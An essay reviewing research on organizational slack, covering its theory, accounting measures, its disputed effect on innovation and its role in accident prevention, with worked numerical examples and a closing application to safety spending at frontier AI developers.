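# Organizational slack, competition and safety margins, from the theory of the firm to frontier AI developers

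## What organizational slack is and how it is measured

Organizational slack is what a firm has left over once it has paid everyone whose cooperation it needs, including workers, suppliers, lenders, owners and the tax authorities. It can be cash with no assigned use, a larger staff than the work demands, wages above the going rate, idle machines or unused credit. Economists were already writing about idle capacity and bloated staffs in the 1940s, but the term comes from Richard Cyert and James March, of the Carnegie School of behavioral economists. They used it in a 1956 paper and built it into a general account of business decisions in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* (Sigerstad, 2004) reviews five decades of research and finds that researchers agree only that slack exists.

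Researchers disagree about whether slack is useful. Some regard it as waste that managers keep from shareholders, while others see it as a source of money for experiments or a cushion that lets a firm absorb a shock without harm to its core work. (Rationalist writers use the same word for a related idea, the absence of binding constraints on what an agent does.) The dispute matters in practice wherever firms compete hard and their failures can hurt people. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a current example. They race one another, and each decides how much money, computing capacity and staff time to spend on making its models safe. If competition deprives firms of the resources they need to be careful, it is important to know what those resources are and whether anyone can measure them.

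### The firm as a coalition

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard described an organization as a balance between inducements and contributions. A worker contributes effort in return for a wage, and stays as long as the wage and conditions compare well with what other jobs offer. Suppliers, customers and investors make similar comparisons. Herbert Simon adopted this idea, and Cyert and March made it the basis of a theory in which the firm is a coalition of people with different aims. Their list of members, which Sigerstad reproduces, includes managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers, customers, lawyers, tax collectors and regulatory agencies. They thought it impossible to define the boundary of such a coalition permanently.

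Each member of the coalition has a minimum payment below which it will leave or withhold its cooperation. To hold together, the firm must pay out the sum of these minimums. Cyert and March defined slack as the "disparity between the resources available to the organization" and the payments that maintain the coalition (quoted in Suzuki 2013, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*). In symbols, *S* = *R* − *P*, where *S* is slack, *R* is resources and *P* is required payments.

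Cyert and March use "payment" broadly. Their examples of slack payments are dividends larger than shareholders need to stay invested, prices lower than customers need to keep buying, wages higher than needed to retain staff, perks for executives, and departments that grow faster than their contribution warrants. By this definition, a firm can have a great deal of slack without any idle resources, for example if it has a skeleton staff but pays lavish dividends.

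*Decision making in Economics* (2020) describes Simon's contrast between classical and organizational theories of the firm. In classical theory, the owners receive all the surplus as profit, while in organizational theory the participants bargain over it. To survive in a competitive market, a perfectly rational firm must earn the maximum profit available, whereas Simon's firm needs only a positive profit.

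### A good year and a bad one

A firm with revenue of 100 million and required payments of 88 million has slack of 12 million. It may keep some of this in the bank, and it spends the rest on comfortable salaries and a larger head office than the business needs.

The outcome then depends on how fast the members' demands change. In Cyert and March's theory, demands follow an aspiration level, the result that a member or a firm treats as good enough. This level adjusts slowly to the past results of the firm and its rivals. To illustrate the lag with a simple rule that is not Cyert and March's own equation, suppose required payments rise each year by a quarter of the previous year's slack. Suppose also that revenue jumps to 111 in the second year and drops to 97 in the third.

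| Year | Revenue | Required payments | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 2, good | 111 | 91 | 20 |
| 3, bad | 97 | 96 | 1 |

Revenue falls by 14 between the second year and the third, but slack absorbs the loss and every member still receives enough to stay. A firm that had let required payments rise to the full 111 in the good year would now be 14 short, and would have to borrow, break promises or lose some of the people it depends on. The table also shows that slack falls by more than revenue does, by 19, because the members have got used to part of the good year's gains and now consider 5 more of it their due.

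Cyert and March argued that slack stabilizes a firm in two ways, and both apply here. It provides an emergency reserve in bad times, and in good times it absorbs the surplus before anyone sees it as profit to be claimed, which slows the rise in demands. If the firm had announced the whole 20 as free cash, the unions and the shareholders would probably have asked for more than 5 of it.

In a 1959 paper that Sigerstad quotes, they also remark that when resources become scarce, members bargain again and excess payments are cut, but the cuts need not reduce the demands that grew most during the good years. They fall where members have the least power to resist, so a department that gained nothing in the good years can still lose staff in a downturn.

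### Why slack appears without a plan

Firms in this theory satisfice rather than maximize. Satisficing is Simon's word for searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. When business improves faster than aspirations rise, results exceed what anyone is demanding, and the excess becomes slack without anyone having to decide on it. Cyert and March wrote that they had seen no significant evidence of firms consciously rationalizing their slack.

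Nonprofit Quarterly's *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets* defines slack as the difference between satisficing and maximizing. This definition combines money a firm failed to earn with money it received. If our firm earned 100 but could have earned 106 with more effort, it never received the missing 6. That loss is close to what the economist Harvey Leibenstein called X-inefficiency, the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest it could achieve. The firm did receive the 12, and somebody has it. Only the 12 can directly cushion a bad year, though a firm in trouble may also find the 6 by working harder.

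In standard economic theory, slack is zero in equilibrium. As long as firms in an industry earn more than they need to keep their members, new firms enter and bid prices down and wages up, until revenue just covers required payments, including a normal return to the owners. The lag rule above also brings slack towards zero if revenue is constant. A quarter of the remaining slack turns into required payments each year, so the 12 shrinks to 9, then to 6.75, and so on. Entry removes slack by lowering revenue, but under the lag rule slack shrinks because members come to expect more. This would happen even in a firm with no rivals, so a loss of slack is not necessarily due to competition. Under the same rule, slack persists only if revenue keeps growing. Growth of 3 a year holds it at 12, since 3 is a quarter of 12.

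The claim that nobody plans slack has held up less well than the rest of the theory. Sigerstad doubts that members bargain for overpayments without knowing that they are overpayments, and reports later work in which managers deliberately pad their budgets. In one economic model from that literature, owners accept less than the maximum profit to hide the industry's profitability from rivals. Even an efficient design may include some slack. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* models a firm whose members have different information and goals. For example, a division manager may be the only one who knows what a project will cost. If head office funds whatever the manager claims, the manager can overstate the cost and keep the difference, but if it funds only projects with very high returns, it rejects good ones. The best policy in the model is to require a return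 above the cost of capital and to accept slack in some circumstances and underfunded projects in others.

Sigerstad followed car manufacturers and their suppliers to test whether slack grew in rich environments and shrank in lean ones, as Cyert and March's theory implies. The richness of the environment made little practical difference. What a firm had done with its slack before was by far the best predictor of what it did later. The study covers only one industry and relies on accounting data, whose faults are described below, but it suggests that habit and policy affect slack more than the theory allowed.

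### Two occasions for search

A firm that settles for good enough looks for something better only when prompted, most obviously by failure. When results fall below its aspiration level, the firm begins what Cyert and March called problemistic search, looking for a remedy close to the symptom and to what it already does. For example, if sales miss their target, the sales department tries to fix sales. The search stops when results are acceptable again.

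On this account, struggling firms should innovate more than successful ones. Cyert and March made this prediction but, as *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) recounts, conceded that the evidence of the time did not support it. They used slack to explain the mismatch. Success produces slack, which pays for projects that some department badly wants but that a tight budget would have ruled out. Later writers call this slack search. It is not aimed at any particular problem and can range further from current practice. *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) combines both ideas in a model of shipbuilding firms, in which research spending rises when performance is low and also when there are excess resources. Whether slack helps innovation on balance is still disputed.

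The two kinds of search interfere with each other. Suzuki argues that a firm with ample slack misses its targets less often, because it can make small cost cuts to meet them, and so has fewer occasions to ask what went wrong. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) also examines this effect, arguing that the slack that protects a firm from adversity can hide signals the firm needed to notice. A plant with many spare pumps, for example, has fewer stoppages, so its managers have less reason to find out why the pumps keep failing, even though slack gives them the time and money to do so.

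### Kinds of slack

In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), L. J. Bourgeois complained that writers had discussed slack for almost two decades mostly without trying to measure it, and proposed measures that researchers could take from published accounts. Bourgeois also redefined slack as a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adapt to internal or external pressure and start changes in strategy. Cyert and March had defined it as the resources left over after necessary payments, so the same money can count as slack under one definition and not the other. For example, an excessive bonus paid last year was slack by Cyert and March's definition, but it isn't a cushion now because the organization can't recover the money.

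If slack is a cushion, it matters how quickly a firm can use it. In 1983 Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh sorted slack by ease of recovery into available, recoverable and potential slack. In 1986 Singh instead divided it into unabsorbed and absorbed slack. In 1988 Mark Sharfman and colleagues sorted slack by how many uses a resource could serve, distinguishing high-discretion from low-discretion slack. Suzuki treats the three schemes as nearly equivalent, and the table follows him. The ratios are the usual ones, as listed by Johnson, Minton and Ray (2003) in *Virtual Flexibility*.

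| Kind | Other labels | Examples | Usual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed slack | Available; high-discretion | Cash, marketable securities | Current assets ÷ current liabilities |
| Absorbed slack | Recoverable; low-discretion | Extra office staff, excess inventory, spare machine capacity | Selling, general and administrative expenses ÷ sales |
| Potential slack | None in common use | Unused capacity to borrow or to issue shares | Debt ÷ equity (a lower figure means more slack) |

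The labels correspond only approximately. According to Johnson and colleagues, the 1988 scheme puts low-skilled labor and raw materials in the high-discretion group with cash because a manager can put them to many uses, even though a firm that employs surplus laborers has absorbed their cost. Credit lines are also high-discretion, but Bourgeois and Singh's scheme would class them as potential slack. Skilled labor is low-discretion because it is hard to move to other work, so a firm with too many tax lawyers can't use them to fill a shortage of welders.

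Absorbed slack is also expensive to recover. According to *Cost stickiness, absorbed slack and enterprise risks*, firms must pay to dismiss people and dispose of equipment, and specialized resources have few uses beyond the one the firm acquired them for. A firm that needs 5 million this month can draw on cash in the bank, but closing half a floor of head office may not produce 5 million until next year.

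### The ratios and what they miss

Suppose the firm from the first example ends its ordinary year with 18 in cash, 10 owed by customers and 12 in inventory, for a total of 40 in current assets. Its plant is worth another 40. It owes 20 due within a year and 20 in long-term debt, and the owners' equity is 40. It had sales of 100 and spent 22 on selling, general and administrative expenses. The current ratio is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0, the expense ratio is 22 ÷ 100 = 0.22, and debt to equity is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5.

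The 88 does not appear in any of these figures, because the accounts record what the firm paid rather than what it had to pay. They would be the same if required payments had been 80 or 98. Bourgeois and Singh acknowledged that nobody knows the zero-slack level for a given firm, so the absolute amount of slack cannot be measured. A 1970s researcher quoted by Sigerstad added that an exact figure would require perfect knowledge of every alternative open to the firm and of the full potential of everyone who works there.

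Bourgeois and Singh got around this problem by measuring changes from year to year. Another common method is to compare a firm with its industry's average. If rivals average 1.5, 0.18 and 0.8 on the three ratios, our firm looks slack on all of them. But if the whole industry has excess slack, a firm with somewhat less excess will look lean, and if the whole industry has cut too much, a firm that has done the same will look normal. The choice of method also changes the findings. In the dissertation *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy*, absolute measures of slack were consistently related to firms' strategies, while Bourgeois's relative measures were not statistically significant.

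Slack is hard to measure partly because firms can convert one kind into another. If the firm borrows 20 and leaves it in the bank, its current ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.0, a large increase in unabsorbed slack, while its debt-to-equity ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.0, a decrease in potential slack. The firm now holds cash that it could previously have borrowed, and it pays interest on it. A researcher who looked only at the current ratio would conclude that the firm had become much safer.

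Researchers disagree on whether a higher debt ratio means more slack or less. *How do executives' synergistic allocation and organizational slack drive enterprise technological innovation?* measures slack as the average of the current ratio, the ratio of liabilities to assets, and a cost ratio. It counts more debt as more slack because creditors have supplied more funds. On that index our firm scores (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.23) ÷ 3 = 0.91, assuming it pays interest of 1. Suppose it then borrows 20 and spends it all on new plant. Liabilities rise to 60 against assets of 100, interest doubles, and the index rises to 0.95, although the firm has no more cash than before and has used up borrowing capacity it might have needed in a crisis. Averaging is doubtful in any case, because a single score may not describe anything the firm actually has. Sigerstad reports an early finding by Sharfman that excess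 working capital, inventory and capacity did not rise and fall together.

The expense ratio is a particularly doubtful measure of slack where safety is concerned. It counts a redundant vice-president and an indispensable compliance officer in the same way, so cutting either one registers as a reduction in slack. It also misses a lot of slack, such as surplus production-line workers, whose wages usually count toward the cost of goods sold.

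Managers also hide slack in their budgets. Sigerstad cites a 1998 review reporting that 80 percent of managers admitted to budgeting for slack and that slack accounted for between 20 and 40 percent of costs. These figures are imprecise because they rest on self-reports and estimates. Slack can also leave the firm's books. In Sigerstad's data, inventory fell at the car manufacturers and rose at their suppliers. The manufacturers could still call on the parts through their contracts, but the suppliers owned them, so a study of the manufacturers alone would have shown only a fall in slack.

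Accounts do not record time or attention. *Cut them some slack*, a study of hospital staff, defines slack as time, budget or capacity above the minimum that a task needs, which is closer to what a nurse would mean by the word. Data envelopment analysis, an alternative to the ratios, compares the inputs and outputs of similar units with those of the best performers among them. *How slack resource affects hospital financial performance* uses it alongside a money-based measure for public hospitals in Beijing. The method usefully counts beds and staff instead of money, but it defines slack relative to the best performers in the sample, so a ward that has cut too many beds or staff can set the standard for the others.

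Researchers still use the ratios because they are easy to calculate. Naibaho and Hardiata used the same three in their study of 678 companies in Southeast Asia, with data for 2019 to 2023. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), a meta-analysis of 66 studies, found that all three kinds of slack were positively related to financial performance. But profitable firms accumulate cash and borrow less, so part of that relation would appear even if slack had no effect on performance. *Reeling in the Slack* (2024), a review of 229 studies, reports that researchers still categorize and measure seemingly identical kinds of slack in different ways. A ratio can show that a firm could pay for something, but it is poor evidence of whether the people doing a particular job have any spare capacity.

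### A rich firm with one tired engineer

Suppose our firm runs a chemical plant. It has 18 million in cash and a comfortable current ratio, but its only safety engineer works sixty hours a week and is four months behind on inspections.

The firm has plenty of unabsorbed slack but the engineer has none, because slack does not spread evenly through an organization. A total for the whole firm can hide the fact that there is none where it is needed. To turn the cash into engineering hours, someone has to notice the backlog, win the argument for a new post, find a candidate and train her on this particular plant, which is why skilled labor is low-discretion slack. Edith Penrose, whose *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) is the other classic account of unused resources inside firms, held that managers who are fully occupied with existing operations are unlikely to perceive new threats.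 The same is presumably true of engineers, so the person best placed to report the shortage may have no time to see how bad it has become.

The firm also lacks redundancy, which means having a second component or person able to do a job if the first fails. If the engineer falls ill, the inspections stop. Holding ten times as much cash would not give the firm any more redundancy. It could also have redundancy without slack, if it had two engineers who could do each other's work but were both fully booked. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Friedberg's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes slack as hidden reserves "or redundancies".

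The safety margin is the distance between a plant's operating conditions and the point at which it fails dangerously. If a vessel would burst at 16 bar and runs at 6, its margin is 10 bar, however exhausted the engineer is. But her exhaustion makes it less likely that anyone will find the corrosion that has lowered the bursting point to 9. Slack and redundancy help people maintain or restore a margin, but a plant with no money to spare can run well within its limits for years, and a rich plant's margin can gradually shrink.

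Suppose now that the firm hires a second engineer, and that she is idle for a third of her time in a quiet year. The expense ratio rises slightly, and a consultant looking for savings will call the post waste. A single quiet year cannot show this, because a resource is waste only if the firm could give it up without loss in bad years as well as good ones. Some safety resources do turn out to be waste, and some do harm. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* notes that extra people, equipment and procedures multiply the interactions in a complex system, and that workers can place too much trust in the extra barriers. It also cites a hospital ward that used two automated drug-dispensing cabinets because demand was so uneven through the day. The second cabinet compensated for a fault in the scheduling.

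Cyert and March include the regulator in their list of coalition members. If the regulator makes a second engineer a condition of the plant's license, the firm can no longer cut her salary of, say, 0.2 million in a bad year. The inspections get done, while required payments rise from 88 to 88.2 million and slack falls from 12 to 11.8 million.

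## Does slack help or hurt innovation?

To test whether slack is waste or a useful reserve, researchers have mostly studied innovation. A firm with no slack is likely to postpone work on new products and processes, because it can do so for a year without losing customers. But a firm with a lot of slack may spend the extra money on something less valuable than innovation.

### Why experiments need spare money

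Suppose a project costs 1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in 20 million. On average it returns twice its cost, but a manager who backs only one will probably lose the money. The firm in the earlier example had slack of 12 million in its ordinary year. If it could free 10 million of that for ten such projects, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. After its bad year, with slack of 1 million, it could back only one project, with a 90 percent chance of losing its whole reserve. The expected return per dollar is the same in both years, but only in the ordinary year does the firm have enough slack to fund a tenth project after nine failures.

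Slack also makes it harder for managers to block each other's proposals. Suzuki argues that when money is tight, rival managers examine each other's uncertain proposals closely before approving any. In a firm with uncommitted money, a department can try its idea without first convincing every other department.

Research also suffers when its funding stops and starts. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, notes that firms find it costly to scale research up or down quickly, and that outside investors charge a lot to finance it because they can't judge its prospects. A laboratory that loses half its chemists in a bad year can't easily rehire them, so cash that covers a temporary shortfall protects several years of earlier work.

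In the best-known examples, companies give employees time for side projects. MIT ILP's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* recounts that 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time this way, and Google credits Gmail to a similar 20 percent rule. These examples are weak evidence because companies publicize the side projects that succeeded and rarely count the hours spent on the others. *Rhetorical or Genuine Slack Time?* (Bertels, 2024) also found that many research organizations give their staff too much other work to use such time effectively.

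### The free cash flow argument

The best-known case against slack comes from agency theory, which treats managers as agents who may serve themselves rather than the shareholders who employ them. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen applied it to free cash flow, the cash a firm has left after funding every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. If all such projects would take 7 million of our firm's 12 million, the other 5 million is free cash flow. Shareholders would do better to receive this money and invest it elsewhere. But managers may keep it and spend it on a poor acquisition or an unrelated line of business, because running a larger firm brings them more power and usually more pay.

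Jensen's remedy was debt. A firm in debt must pay interest every year, which leaves its managers less cash to spend as they please. In the terms of the previous section, the owners use up potential slack to stop managers from spending unabsorbed slack.

Suzuki (2015), in *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D*, also reports a second complaint from agency theorists, that managers with ample slack avoid risky work such as research. The two complaints lead to different predictions. A firm with ample slack should start many poor projects if its managers spend the slack on pet projects, but few projects if slack makes them timid.

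Both sides accept that slack pays for projects that an ordinary budget review would reject. They disagree about whether the review would have been right. A department's enthusiasm doesn't settle that question, since departments want their pet projects too. A review is probably most reliable when the returns will come soon and are easy to estimate, as with a cheaper way to make an existing product. It is much less reliable for work in a new field. In his 2013 review, Suzuki accordingly proposes that slack reduces exploitative innovation, which refines what a firm already knows, and increases exploratory innovation, which seeks knowledge outside its current business. He derives this from theory and does not test it. He also thinks agency theorists may be too optimistic in assuming that shareholders know as well as managers do how to make a firm more valuable.

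### Nohria and Gulati's inverted U

Most later work cites *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* by Nohria and Gulati (1996), a study of 264 functional departments in two multinational corporations. They measured slack by asking how much a department's output would suffer if it lost 10 percent of its people's time or 10 percent of its annual budget. If the answer was "hardly at all", the department had a lot of slack. This question avoids some of the faults of accounting ratios because it concerns a particular department and covers time as well as money, so it would have detected the overworked safety engineer's lack of slack even though the employer had 18 million in the bank.

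Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack and lower in those with very little or a great deal. Nohria and Gulati attribute this to two effects of slack. It encourages people to experiment, but it also weakens discipline over the experiments, so managers choose projects less carefully and are slower to stop bad ones.

A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how the two forces combine. Suppose a department starts one experiment for each percentage point of its budget that is slack. With no slack, an experiment would have a 40 percent chance of success, and each point of slack lowers that chance by *k* percentage points. The expected number of successes is the number of experiments times the chance that each succeeds.

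| Slack (% of budget) | Experiments | Expected successes, *k* = 2 | Expected successes, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The peak is at a slack of 20/*k* percent of the budget. If discipline decays quickly (*k* = 2), the best amount is 10 percent, and a department with 15 percent does no better than one with 5. If it decays slowly (*k* = 0.5), the peak is at 40 percent, and a researcher whose departments all had less slack than that would see only the rising part of the curve. The same two forces can therefore produce a rise and fall in one sample and a steady increase in another.

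In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, a second article on the same 264 departments, Nohria and Gulati (1997) advised managers and theorists to ask how much slack is best instead of whether it is good or bad.

### Later tests of the curve

Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the test with company data instead of a survey, using a large sample of publicly traded US firms from 1993 to 2011. They found a similar relation between financial slack and investment in research and development, which held during economic downturns. But research spending measures what a firm puts into innovation, not the results. Nohria and Gulati attribute the downward half of the curve to firms with too much slack running their projects badly. That should reduce the results of research more than the amount spent on it, and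 spending might even rise if a firm fails to cancel bad projects.

*Does Slack Impact Innovation Productivity?* (2024) comes closer to testing the explanation. It follows 449 manufacturing firms over six years and measures the extra revenue associated with a given increase in research spending. It compares each firm with itself in other years, so permanent differences between firms cannot produce the result. Available slack, such as cash, had an inverted-U relation with this measure, while recoverable and potential slack had no significant relation with it. This agrees less well with the 1996 study than it appears, because Nohria and Gulati asked about staff time and operating budgets, which are mostly recoverable (absorbed) slack, and that kind had no significant relation here.

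Greve separates research from the decision to launch its results. Among the shipbuilders he studied, poor performance went with more research and more launches. He argues that managers launch innovations when poor results make them more willing to accept risk. A prosperous shipyard with money to spare might therefore do much research but launch few of the results until orders fell. Slack also went with more research, even though much slack comes from good performance, which went with less. Using profits to measure slack would therefore have wrongly suggested that slack goes with less research.

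Having spare cash does not always lead firms to invest more in research, either. *Problematic search, slack search and institutional logic in corporate R&D strategy* studied Taiwanese electronics firms and found that only those in a business group were more inclined to invest in research when they had unabsorbed slack.

### Slack and profits

Many more studies examine profits or other measures of performance. The 2004 meta-analysis *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* covered 80 samples with 54,249 observations and found that all three kinds of slack were positively related to performance. In the largest recent synthesis, *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (2019), Carnes, Xu and colleagues found that the aggressiveness and complexity of firms' moves against rivals accounted for part of the relation between slack and performance. They also report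 that Damanpour's 1991 meta-analysis found a generally positive relation between slack and innovation, though results since then have remained mixed.

A positive average correlation is consistent with an inverted U. Pooled correlations measure a linear trend, which slopes upward if most firms lie to the left of the peak. If so, and if the relation is causal, the typical firm in these samples had too little slack.

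The kind of slack may matter more than the amount. Justin Tan and Mike Peng's 2003 research on state-owned enterprises in China found that unabsorbed slack, such as cash, went with better performance, as Cyert and March would expect, while absorbed slack, such as surplus staff and overheads, went with worse performance, as Jensen would expect. They also found a curved relationship between slack and performance. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, 2011) cites them among those who used such a curve to reconcile the two theories. State-owned firms are a special case, however, because many kept workers on for political reasons.

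Bradley and colleagues followed 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years. As they expected, the relation between financial slack and profit was most positive in markets that were both hostile, with low growth and scarce resources, and stable, with little change from year to year. They reason that investors prefer fast-changing industries, so a new firm in a stable one has to finance its own ideas. If they are right, firms can benefit most from slack in the markets where it is hardest to build up.

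### Cause and effect

Nearly all of these results are correlations, and success creates slack as well as resulting from it. The 2004 meta-analysis offers a partial check. If slack takes time to improve performance, last year's slack should predict this year's results better than this year's slack does. The researchers expected this pattern but did not find it for recoverable and potential slack, where studies that used earlier slack figures found no stronger relation than studies that used current ones. This is consistent with good results producing slack, but also with slack improving results within the year.

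A different problem with Nohria and Gulati's curve is that innovation can use up slack. A department in the middle of several new projects has little time to spare because the projects are using it, while a department that is trying nothing new can lose a tenth of its hours and barely notice. Innovation would then be low where slack was high even if slack had no effect on discipline.

Their survey also relied on people's own estimates. A manager who fears a budget cut has a reason to exaggerate the harm of losing 10 percent, and managers who pad their budgets have the strongest reason to do so. Some of the departments that appeared to have the least slack may therefore have had a lot of it.

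Better causal evidence comes from the academic calendar. *Slack Time and Innovation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports a sharp rise in innovative projects posted on a major crowdfunding platform when colleges were on break. Colleges set their breaks without regard to how these projects are going, so a project's success can't explain the extra free time. The free time seemed to help more by letting people finish the routine tasks needed to launch a project than by giving them room to think of new ideas. The evidence concerns individuals and small teams, and it shows that some free time helps but not whether a much larger amount would hurt.

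### Where is the peak?

The downward half of the curve has less support than the upward half. Lewis, citing a 2006 study by Herold and colleagues, says the evidence for the decline depends on a few firms with unusually high slack. Without those firms, the data may show only diminishing returns, with each extra million helping less than the one before. A manager facing diminishing returns may decide that further slack isn't worth its cost, but cutting slack could increase innovation only if the firm were past the peak of an inverted U.

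Theory does not settle the shape of the curve either. Suzuki complains that those who propose an inverted U explain neither why the curve isn't U-shaped nor what determines the best amount of slack. Innovation could follow a U shape if a little spare money were enough to end close scrutiny of projects, but a department had to save a large sum before it could begin any serious experiment. Innovation would then fall at first as slack increased and rise later. Researchers have reported a U-shaped relation between slack and risk taking. Others have argued that firms try to keep a certain stock of slack and do more research when it runs low, in which case less slack would mean more research.

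Even if the inverted U is right, a manager can't easily use it. Lewis points out that in practice it amounts to advising firms to hold about as much slack as similar firms do. Rivals may keep their reserves secret, and the average takes no account of a firm's own plans. A reserve of 10 million would cover two years of research at a company that spends 5 million a year on it, but only about a week at one that spends 500 million, so Lewis proposes measuring slack as a proportion of research spending. He also objects to counting all cash as slack, since money set aside for a planned expense is not spare.

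Under his proposal, the right proportion is still hard to determine. A firm with many different projects may need less slack, because one project's success can offset another's failure, or more, because the projects are harder to coordinate. Projects near completion are less likely to fail for technical reasons, but changes to them cost more. There may be no single best amount. *The organizational slack and performance relationship*, which groups firms by their mix of slack, found that high-slack groups outperformed low-slack groups and that different mixes could perform equally well.

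### What carries over to safety research

Safety research resembles exploratory innovation because nobody can predict what a given project will return. In a passage that Suzuki quotes, Cyert and March expected managers short of slack to look for cuts in activities, such as research, "for which the connection with major goals is difficult to calculate concretely". A study of a hazard that may never occur is at least as hard to defend in a budget meeting. It is therefore reasonable to expect a firm that is losing slack to cut such work early, although none of the studies above measured safety research.

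The reverse inference, that a firm with more slack will do more safety research, is much weaker because the benefits of avoiding an accident go largely to customers, neighbors and sometimes rivals. A successful new product, by contrast, earns money for the firm that developed it. Suppose a safety project costs 1 million and prevents expected harm of 3 million, of which only 0.5 million would have fallen on the firm. Society gains 2 million, but the shareholders lose 0.5 million. By Jensen's test, the project is a misuse of free cash flow, as an unnecessary head office would be. Slack lets an executive who cares about safety fund the project anyway, but another executive might use the same money to enter a new market.

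The amount of slack that is best for innovation may be wrong for safety, because these studies count innovation as a benefit regardless of any harm the new product does. Greve found that poor performance was associated with more launches, which is encouraging if the concern is that good ideas never leave the laboratory. The finding is less encouraging for a frontier AI developer if commercial trouble makes its managers more willing to release a model whose dangers they don't yet understand.

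Weak discipline could be a worse problem in safety research than in product development. A product that nobody wants usually fails in the market within a few years, and the firm learns from the failure, but a safety method that doesn't work can go unnoticed for as long as nothing goes wrong. A well-funded safety team therefore needs someone outside it to test its methods.

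## How spare capacity prevents accidents, and how it is worn away

Innovation researchers judge slack by the products and profits that follow it, while accident researchers look at whether it helps people contain failures. When a pump fails or a delivery is late, people need time, stock or extra staff to stop a local fault from spreading. Accident researchers have identified several ways spare capacity helps, and some reasons why even careful organizations tend to lose it.

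### Buffers and coupling

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson argued that organizations try to shield their core work from outside shocks. A refinery, for example, runs best when crude oil arrives and fuel leaves at a steady rate. Supply and demand both vary, so the firm puts storage tanks at both ends, which Thompson called buffering. The tanks cost money and produce nothing, but they keep a late delivery from forcing an abrupt shutdown. Shutting down and restarting are among the most dangerous things a refinery does.

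Friedberg describes an unofficial version of the same thing, the stockpiles of parts that build up around a factory in case supplies fail. A team with two days' parts in hand can keep working while the team upstream repairs its machine. When Western managers adopted just-in-time methods from Japan, they treated these stocks as waste. He argues that the early cuts improved performance because much of the stock was unnecessary, but later cuts removed stock that the factory needed.

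Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, made this dependence between parts central to the study of disasters. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident nobody could have foreseen if it is also complex, meaning that its parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A university is complex too, but it is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom spreads quickly to the others. Slack loosens coupling by putting time or stock between the parts.

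Perrow was pessimistic about making complex, tightly coupled systems safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) disputes this. It argues that engineers choose these designs because they often do more and run more efficiently, and that a simpler, decoupled design could usually meet the same basic goals. If so, coupling is partly an economic decision, and a firm under pressure to be efficient will probably accept more of it.

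### Why the last spare hour matters most

The overworked safety engineer in the earlier example shows how spare time acts as a buffer. Suppose she reviews reports of possible faults, each taking a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, reports arrive at random and review times vary at random. The average time from a report's arrival to the end of its review is then 1/(1 − *u*) days, where *u* is her utilization, the fraction of her time spent on reviews.

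| Share of time busy | Average days to finish a report | Average number of reports on her desk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 |

If an employer raises a reviewer's load from 80 to 95 percent of her capacity, she finishes 19 percent more reports, but each one takes four times as long, including the time it waits to be read. The accounts show the extra output but not the delay, during which a report of a dangerous fault may sit unread.

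The delay comes from unevenness in when reports arrive and how long they take. If reports arrived at fixed intervals and all took exactly a day, she could be busy almost all the time with no queue. When they arrive at random, she can't use the spare hours from a quiet Monday morning to handle a rush on Thursday.

Low slack also slows recovery. If a worker who can finish one report a day is away for ten working days, 8 reports pile up when they arrive at 80 percent of her capacity, and 9.5 when they arrive at 95 percent. After she returns, she reduces the backlog by 0.2 reports a day in the first case and clears it in 40 working days. In the second, she reduces it by 0.05 a day and needs 190 working days, or about nine months.

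In the model, she works equally well however long the queue is, which is an optimistic assumption. *Reimagining the Intensive Care Unit as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a loop in which fuller wards leave staff less time to prevent infections. Patients who catch infections stay longer, so the wards fill further.

### Spare people and overlapping checks

If Perrow was right, some organizations should have had far more disasters than they did. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley began to study several of them, which it called high-reliability organizations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck.

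Before each aircraft lands on a carrier, sailors must set four engines for its weight and speed so that they can absorb its force when it catches a cable. Two stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Most are doing other jobs and speak up only if they hear something unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a reportable setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

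A ship has no room for two complete crews, so the Navy provides redundancy in two other ways. Some units normally run below capacity so that each can take on the work of a neighboring unit that fails. Many officers and senior sailors also know several jobs besides their own and can fill in during an emergency. The first method requires idle capacity, while the second requires time for training but then gives the ship a reserve even when everyone is fully occupied.

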